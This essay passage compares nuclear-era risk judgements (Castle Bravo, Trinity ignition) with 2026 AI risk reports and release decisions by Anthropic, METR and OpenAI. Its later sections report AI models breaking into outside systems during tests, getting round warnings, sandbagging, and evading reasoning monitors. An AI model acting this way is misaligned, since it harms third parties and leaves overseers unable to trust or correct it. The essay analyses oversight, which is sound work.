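Bravo burned lithium deuteride, the solid fuel that the Soviet Union had used the year before. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the lighter of the two natural forms of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses easily with the deuterium. Only about 7.5 percent of natural lithium is lithium-6, so Los Alamos enriched the lithium in the fuel to 40 percent lithium-6, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how courts should handle lawsuits against particle colliders.

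The designers assumed that the other 60 percent, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. Slow neutrons do not split it, but a fast neutron can break it into helium, tritium and another neutron. Fusion between deuterium and tritium releases neutrons that are easily fast enough. The lithium-7 therefore supplied extra tritium without using up neutrons, and Ord writes that it contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

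The predicted yield was 5 megatons according to Ord, 6 according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), and 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The Archive adds that the government still classifies the details of how the miscalculation happened, so the public explanation may be incomplete.

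### The islanders and the Lucky Dragon

The fireball drew millions of tons of pulverised coral into the sky. Within five hours, radioactive dust was falling on Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away. The dust whitened people's hair and stuck to their skin. The National Security Archive describes children playing in it. The military task force that ran the test evacuated Rongelap two days later.

The Archive counts 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen among the evacuees. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a government history of the fallout, gives a higher figure of about 665 overexposed island residents, probably because it includes people the task force did not evacuate. In April, representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. Islanders harmed by Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

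Fallout also covered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, which was outside the zone the Americans had closed to shipping. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed a blood infection and the more than 70 transfusions he had received, a view Kunkle and Ristvet report at length. The Archive describes liver ailments that the radiation may have made worse. Kuboyama needed the transfusions because of the fallout, so the test contributed to his death on either account.

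Kunkle and Ristvet found that the winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. They reject the explanation that the wind had shifted, which Strauss gave to reporters and *The Bravo Accident* repeats. They also argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if Bravo had exploded with its predicted yield, because the size of the mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. The mistake about lithium-7 made the contamination worse, but the main cause was a separate mistake about where fallout comes from.

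### Why Ord connects Bravo with the air

The yield forecast and the ignition calculation came from the same laboratory. Both concerned fusion between light nuclei and required physicists to decide which reactions to include. By 1954 the physicists had spent much longer on the problem and knew much more about fusion than at Trinity. Ord thinks we should have demanded less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation. Since such an error later happened in a somewhat similar situation, he is not sure the scientists can claim to have managed the risk successfully.

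The comparison has some force, because the Bravo forecast went wrong by leaving out a reaction, the kind of failure Percy Bridgman had warned about in 1946. But one error is not enough to show how often such errors happen. Mike's yield, 10.4 megatons, was close to the 10 its designers had planned. Later in the Castle series, Romeo produced about three times its predicted yield, but *The Black Hole Case* attributes this to the same assumption about lithium, so it hardly counts as a second mistake. Koon, a device from the Livermore laboratory, fell short of its predicted yield and produced only 0.11 megatons.

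Yield forecasts for new hydrogen bombs were evidently wrong much more than 1 percent of the time. That error rate is evidence about the ignition calculation only if the forecasts and the calculation were about equally hard to get right.

### Adding the risk of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the general problem into a formula. When a safety report gives the probability of a disaster, that figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

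total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of igniting the atmosphere at 3 in a million, the figure Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 if it is. The case in which the argument is sound adds almost exactly 3 in a million to the total risk (3 in a million multiplied by 0.999), and the case in which it is flawed adds 10 in a million (1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 100). The total is about 13 in a million, and more than three quarters of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected loss would be about 30,000 lives.

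These inputs are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if there is one | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 103 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 3.01 |

The second row uses a 1 percent chance of error, the maximum Ord said we should accept. That standard is lenient on its own, because the second part of the risk stays below 3 in a million only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 3 in 10,000.

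The formula also applies when scientists call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did. They mean that the risk is zero if their reasoning is sound, which removes the first part of the formula and leaves the second. Very small estimates have the same limitation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a disaster by creating a black hole. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so the figure is an estimate of the risk if the argument is right, and we can learn very little from it about the total risk.

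### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues tried to find out how common serious flaws are. One study of biomedical journals estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Neither figure applies directly to nuclear physics, where the theory is better and a short calculation is easier to check. But they make it hard to believe that a long argument by a few people has only a one in a million chance of being wrong.

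An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his time knew that radioactive decay produces heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues classify Bravo as a failure of the model, since physicists understood the relevant theory but did not apply it to lithium-7. The theory behind the ignition result, mainly the electrical repulsion between nuclei, was very secure in 1945, so any flaw was more likely to be in the model.

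If the argument behind an estimated risk of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. With an estimate of 50 percent, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of causing a disaster, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. Atmospheric ignition was different because Teller had described a mechanism by which it could happen.

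The weakest point of the method is estimating the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what number to use. An invalid proof of safety doesn't make the thing dangerous, as one of their own examples shows. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying planets or stars, and had put the risk below 1 in 500 million a year. Five years later Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw the experts had missed: people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Correcting for this lowered the limit on the risk to one in a trillion.

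The right estimate of the chance that the atmosphere would ignite if the safety calculation was wrong depends on who was making the estimate and when. Bethe had good reason to expect the air not to burn even if the longer calculation contained an error. Conant had to take the physicists' word for it, and for him an estimate of 1 in 100, if they had made a serious mistake, would not have been absurd.

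### Forecasts and limits

Bravo's designers were trying to predict the bomb's yield. Such a prediction can be too high or too low, and leaving out a source of energy makes it too low. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to set a limit, and they deliberately overestimated the danger to leave a margin for error. A missing reaction would have mattered only if it was large enough to use up that margin.

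A mistake as large as Bravo's could have done that only at extremely high temperatures. If LA-602 had understated the energy from fusion by a factor of three, its lowest safety factor would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.6, and the argument would have failed for air at 100 billion degrees. The same mistake would have made no difference at the far lower temperatures that bombs produce in air.

Bravo itself supports the distinction between a forecast and a limit. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the task force's scientists had asked Los Alamos for the highest possible yield as well as the most likely one. On 18 February they were told that the highest possible yield was about 15 megatons. The designers did not expect such a yield but said that safety planning should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away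 aircraft should stay, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths. The actual yield was far above the best estimate and reached, but did not exceed, the Los Alamos limit.

Ord notes elsewhere that experts use the word "conservative" in two opposite senses. A scientist may mean that it is prudent not to expect anything dramatic, while a safety expert may mean that it is prudent to assume the worst. It was conservative for a bomb designer not to count on any energy from lithium-7, but the conservative choice for whoever had to place the ships and aircraft was to assume that it would release all the energy it could.

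The fallout forecast is harder to reconcile with this reply, because it was a worst-case calculation and it failed. After the Mike test, searchers could account for only about 5 percent of the debris, and many planners concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. For Bravo they therefore expected dangerous fallout to come from a column 15 miles wide beneath it. They then added three safety factors:

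- They counted fallout for 12 hours after the explosion instead of 6.
- They included particles as small as 70 thousandths of a millimetre instead of 100, which doubled the area of the danger zone.
- They widened the zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

On the day of the test, coarse grains of coral fell straight back out of the stratosphere from a cloud about 100 miles wide. The safety factors would have protected the islanders against somewhat worse conditions of the kind the planners had imagined, but they were not enough when the planners were wrong about the source of the fallout.

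Ord and colleagues call the missing quality robustness. A conservative estimate uses the most pessimistic inputs that fit the known data, while a robust one still holds if the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong. LA-602 was certainly conservative, and it was also fairly robust because it combined the radiation argument with a separate one about how much air a bomb could heat. But the fallout forecast supports Ord's general point better than the yield forecast he relies on, because it shows that experts can add generous margins and still leave out a crucial factor.

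The success of Mike had also made the planners less careful. Before that test, they had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. For Castle, they decided to avoid evacuations if they could, partly because they had less money.

### A second team and a red team

Ord suggests two precautions, a separate second team and a "red team" to argue against going ahead, which guard against different failures. A second team reduces the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed. In the worked example, the possibility of a flaw added 10 in a million to the risk. With two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only once in a million cases, and the added risk would fall to 1 in 100 million. But arguments are rarely that independent. If one flaw in ten affected both, they would fail together about once in 10,000 cases, and the added risk would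 fall only to about 1 in a million.

Physicists in 1945 had mostly read the same papers and worked with the same colleagues. A second team would probably have caught an arithmetic error or an unjustified approximation, but it might well have missed the same reaction as the first. The best protection is a different kind of argument. In their safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, for example, Mangano and Steven Giddings assumed at each step that the previous one had failed. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, and that if they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, which would have destroyed dense stars that we can still see.

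The weapons programme did consult outsiders about a possible catastrophe before Mike. Kunkle and Ristvet report that in September 1952 its scientific leaders met oceanographers from the Scripps Institution and engineers from Harvard to discuss whether the explosion could start an underwater landslide and a tsunami. The participants judged the danger too small to justify major changes to the test, but recommended precautions and, if necessary, a warning to populated areas. Los Alamos had fewer people to spare in 1945, but only three people wrote LA-602, so a second opinion on ignition would not have needed a large team.

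A red team is more useful for finding dangers that others have dismissed. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported that some fallout might have come from the top of the cloud, in the stratosphere. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground and would be harmless by then, so they did not treat his report as a safety problem. Somebody whose job was to argue that fallout would reach Rongelap would have had good reason to pursue the report.

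Critics can be wrong too. Commander Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, argued in 1953 that large explosions might set off typhoons. Plank found errors in his reasoning, and the task force's commander withdrew Pate's report. The scientific director, Alvin Graves, thought this too drastic and asked the Weather Bureau to review it. A study of the Castle tests later found no such effect on the weather. Pate also underestimated the danger of fallout. He was one of the firmest believers that debris would stay in the stratosphere, and on that basis he had recommended relaxing the rule that winds should carry the cloud away from inhabited islands.

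For this reason it would be a mistake to simply follow a red team's recommendations. Ord and colleagues propose that one group assess the risk as objectively as it can while another argues that the danger is real, and that the two criticise each other's work and revise it over several rounds. They think such methods, together with independent replication, could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems optimistic when both groups come from the same small community, but even a tenfold reduction would have been worth a few weeks of several physicists' time.

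Somebody would also have had to judge between them. Ord would let the red team argue that even a small remaining chance of ending the world was too great, and physicists have no special authority on that question. Groves could have ruled on it, but he wanted the bomb as much as anyone. A serious red team would therefore have given the scientists a reason to take the question to Stimson or Truman before the Trinity test.

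## AI risk reports and release decisions in 2026

Writers on artificial intelligence were using the ignition story as a warning well before 2026. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, identifies the Trinity test as the one striking precedent for the AI companies' choice to "risk literally everything on the planet". He compares the end of LA-602, where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called for further work, with a passage in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, then its most capable language model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström calls the two caveats eerily similar and points out that the Trinity test and the release of GPT-4 both went ahead.

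Häggström's chronology is wrong. LA-602 dates from thirteen months after Trinity, so the physicists could not have disregarded that sentence when they set off the bomb. Teller's letter of October 1945, in which he admitted that the physicists had relied on long extrapolations, would have supported the argument better. The similar wording also proves little, since scientists often end papers by asking for more research. The two conclusions rested on different kinds of evidence. The physicists had calculated a limit on a physical process, while OpenAI had observed one model in a limited number of trials. Häggström stresses that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter in use.

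In a 2025 paper, the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew on the same story to propose that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said that his own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million. Buck's figure was three in a million, which Horgan had also misreported in this way.

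Compton's figure probably never came from a calculation, so Tegmark was asking the companies to do something the physicists of the 1940s had not done. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. He still had a good reason to ask, because he hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will to set common safety rules.

### Anthropic's finding that the risk was low

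Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered a similar question with a word, rating the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low in its *Risk Report* (2026). The 186-page report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. It dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. In February, the company had rated the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

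A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Such a model, working inside the company or for a customer, might do great harm while hiding what it was doing. Anthropic made eight claims to support its argument that this was improbable. The most important ones follow.

| What Anthropic assessed | Its judgement |
|---|---|
| Whether the models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
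| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and that Anthropic has missed | Low |
| Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had missed | Somewhat likely |

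Reasonable readers can draw very different probabilities from these phrases. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment and that the safeguards would fail to contain it is 1 in 250. If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 70 percent, the chance is about 1 in 3,300, lower by a factor of about thirteen.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that it had not missed a severe and pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. It thought that each reason alone could support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they would fail from different causes. For instance, a model that can detect tests may behave well in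 them and badly elsewhere. If earlier models did the same, the reasons based on earlier models and on alignment tests would fail together. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment and published the result. The review may have caught some errors, but it was not outside scrutiny, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

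### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its opinion of the misalignment argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

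The company and its reviewers reached the same conclusion but disagreed about why it was true. The disagreement matters because a limit on capability may last only until the next model, whereas the nitrogen in the air is no easier to ignite now than it was in 1945. If the July models were safe mostly because they were too weak to do great harm, Anthropic can't carry the conclusion over to a stronger model. Good alignment training might at least have offered some protection there.

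Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have shown a higher risk if the risk had been higher. This criticism is more serious than a disagreement about the rating, because a test that would probably have given a reassuring answer either way is weak evidence of safety. LA-602 does better on this point, since a large enough cross section would have reversed its conclusion.

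The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR says that Anthropic's feedback changed none of its conclusions. Even so, people who read only the public risk report got a more favorable impression than the reviewers did, because Anthropic had left out some examples that led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

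### What outsiders could not see

METR got much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer follow or control it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic set its own thresholds, judged whether it had reached them and could revise them. Since its previous report, it had updated those for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

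METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is sensible if speed is itself a danger, but a company would also want it for commercial reasons. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

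Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outside experts would be most useful in such cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge which evaluators are good. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" the companies' claims, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

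SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, that it shares a building with some of those employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The essay appeared in September, before METR called the misalignment argument inadequate and suggested that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. A reviewer controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to have written either. But Gyges is right about METR's authority. METR could tell the public that it disagreed, if Anthropic let it publish, but it could not stop Anthropic from using a model.

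Review can turn up mistakes even when the reviewers have no authority. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. The company had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

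METR had some effect on an earlier risk report too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February discussion of automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could also have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

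The August report also disclosed a failure unrelated to subtle misalignment. Since May 2025 Anthropic had deployed its leading models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on conversations with contractors, which totaled 133 million. An argument about how well the filters work would not have revealed that they were not running on these conversations.

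### OpenAI's release of a model it rated "Critical"

OpenAI had to decide what to do with a model that it had classified as dangerous. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level requires. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

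| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it is developing |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had paused to improve security |
| 1 September | It announces that Astra is Critical and that the safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
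| November | It releases a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute reports on the cyber abilities of both models |

Four weeks passed between the first conclusion and the release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the danger to the public within a day, whereas the 1949 deliberations over the hydrogen bomb were secret. The Critical rating required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards, even for use inside the company, but did not prohibit release. OpenAI was responsible for judging whether it had those safeguards.

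None of OpenAI's announcements between 7 August and 3 September names anyone who approved the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says "we believe" the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a committee of the board can review it. If those rules still applied in September 2026, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had chosen.

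### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra could be dangerous if misused. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system and turned them into working attacks, while experts watched but were not allowed to help. The outside evidence was slightly weaker. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the failure against hardened targets to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one.

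The case for release rested on the claim that Astra was harder to misuse and better behaved. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, described at length in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses prohibited cyber requests designed to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
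| Tries to get round a warning or barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work, under normal instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning notices deliberate underperformance, after the model has been told to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

OpenAI built the second test after some of its agents, not including Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a security benchmark. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in. The test was meant to find out whether a model stuck on the hardest problems in that benchmark would cheat in a similar way. Astra never did, but OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence about other situations, and it made that caveat more explicit six days after the release.

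Astra did much worse than its predecessor in the last row of the table. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Astra had become better at controlling what it wrote there. On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that such models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. It added in the system card that if the model deliberately underperformed in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

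That admission weakens some of the good news. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and counted about half as many serious signs of misalignment as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it identified those signs by judging the model's written reasoning, so the lower count could mean either that Astra behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less. The tests of Astra's actions are more convincing. So is the finding that monitors with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every attack when OpenAI instructed it to go after the planted target.

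Häggström had made the general objection a year earlier, arguing that safety tests work only if the model is not deceiving the people who run them, so anyone who relies on the tests assumes part of what they are trying to show. This is a little too strong, because the circularity affects only reassuring results, such as good behaviour or a failure to perform a dangerous task. The decision to release Astra depended on several such results. But OpenAI did not need Astra to be honest to discover its cyber abilities, because a model cannot fake a successful attack on a real browser.

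OpenAI also argued for release because models with these skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It could also withdraw the model if something went wrong, although that would not undo an attack that had already succeeded.

### What governments did

In August OpenAI had promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing. The government testing that the system card describes in most detail was by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran four short evaluations of whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. The institute found that Astra could do much more reasoning without writing anything down, and that it followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that Astra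 had abilities that could let it evade monitoring.

The institute had little time and could not complete the tests in which Astra acts on its own over many steps. It therefore made no claim about whether the model would evade monitors in practice. OpenAI released the model anyway. It described the institute as a tester, and none of its announcements mentions needing a government's permission.

On 1 December, three months after the release, the institute published its findings on cyber attacks in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at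 the start. The institute still said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

This confirmed what OpenAI had already told the public about Astra's capabilities. But, as with the weapons programme's Oak Ridge measurements, the independent check came after the act. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported in November that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

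### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the argument about these decisions reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control.

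Hubinger's post told a much larger audience what people in the field had said for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had estimated the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken the year before of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". The post need not have been a blunder or a way of advertising how powerful Anthropic's products were, though Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took it for one or the other. The company was due to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a possible value of $2 trillion.

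Anthropic called the risk from misalignment low in August, and a few weeks later Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. The two statements are compatible because the company was assessing the models it had in July, while Hubinger was considering a decade of stronger ones. Small risks also add up. If Anthropic published a report every six months for ten years, and each covered a period with a half-percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe would be almost 10 percent. Häggström makes this point about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI development. If companies applied that limit to each release separately, humanity's chance of survival could fall below one half after 35 releases.

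Hubinger's figure is a judgement, not a calculation. Axios explains that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That makes it a poor estimate, but not a reassuring one. Someone who says "over 10 percent" because nobody knows how to calculate the risk is in a much weaker position than Bethe was in 1942, who had a physical theory to calculate with.

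Axios quoted no official reply to Coxon from either company, but their leaders did respond in a broader sense. In his essay that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gyges quotes in part, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access its employees have. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not the other companies did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the plan sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano, who had once led its alignment research, joined the board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently.

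Cotra notes that both companies also reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The overall pace did not drop. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei might answer that he had called for all the companies to slow down together. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate. That view fits these facts better than simple praise or the charge of hypocrisy.

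Coxon's word "our" raises the question of who should consent to the risk, which no estimate of its size can answer. In a thought experiment by Häggström, a taxi driver wants to jump a rising bridge at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, but he asks his passengers first. Häggström does not think that everyone on Earth should have a veto, because that would forbid almost any large project. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it. By the autumn of 2026, that was slightly closer. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for his colleagues. Voters now knew that there was a decision to make about AI, whereas Truman had tried in 1949 to keep the debate over the hydrogen bomb secret, but they could not see much of the evidence.

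### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

At the same time, Anthropic was fighting the US government over who may set limits on a model once it exists. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

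Courts disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

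The government has a reasonable point about authority. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a supplier that can change how a weapon system behaves during a war has a power that no democracy would knowingly give a private company. But the government could have met that concern by buying from someone else. Treating the company as a security risk goes further, because it warns other suppliers of what may happen if they ask for similar limits, much as Oppenheimer's hearing warned scientists in 1954.

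Anthropic had one advantage over the GAC scientists who advised Truman, because it owned the model and could refuse to supply it on terms it disliked, while they could withhold only their advice. However, its two conditions concerned how the military would use Claude and would not have limited how capable Anthropic could make the next version.

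## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the judgement that the Trinity test would not ignite the air, Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

| | Ignition, 1942–45 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Groves and the leaders of Los Alamos, apparently without a formal finding | Truman, on the advice of three officials | OpenAI; under its 2025 rules, the chief executive or a delegate |
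| Who knew of the question | The theorists, a few senior officials and some witnesses at the test | Officials, advisers and the Joint Committee, until the press reported it in January 1950 | Anyone who read OpenAI's announcements |
| Quality of the evidence | Sound theory, but no measurement of how readily nitrogen fuses | Good on the bomb's power; poor on the design and on Soviet plans | Strong on the model's cyber abilities; weaker on how it behaves when nobody is testing it |
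| Outside review | None known | Part-time advisers with clearances, most of them veterans of the bomb project | Testers without a veto, including a government institute that had little time |
| Accountability | To a president whom nobody seems to have told | To voters who did not know about the choice | To a company board, and to courts and governments afterwards |
| Reversibility | None once the air was burning | Research could stop, but nobody could unlearn a successful test | OpenAI can withdraw the model but cannot undo harm |
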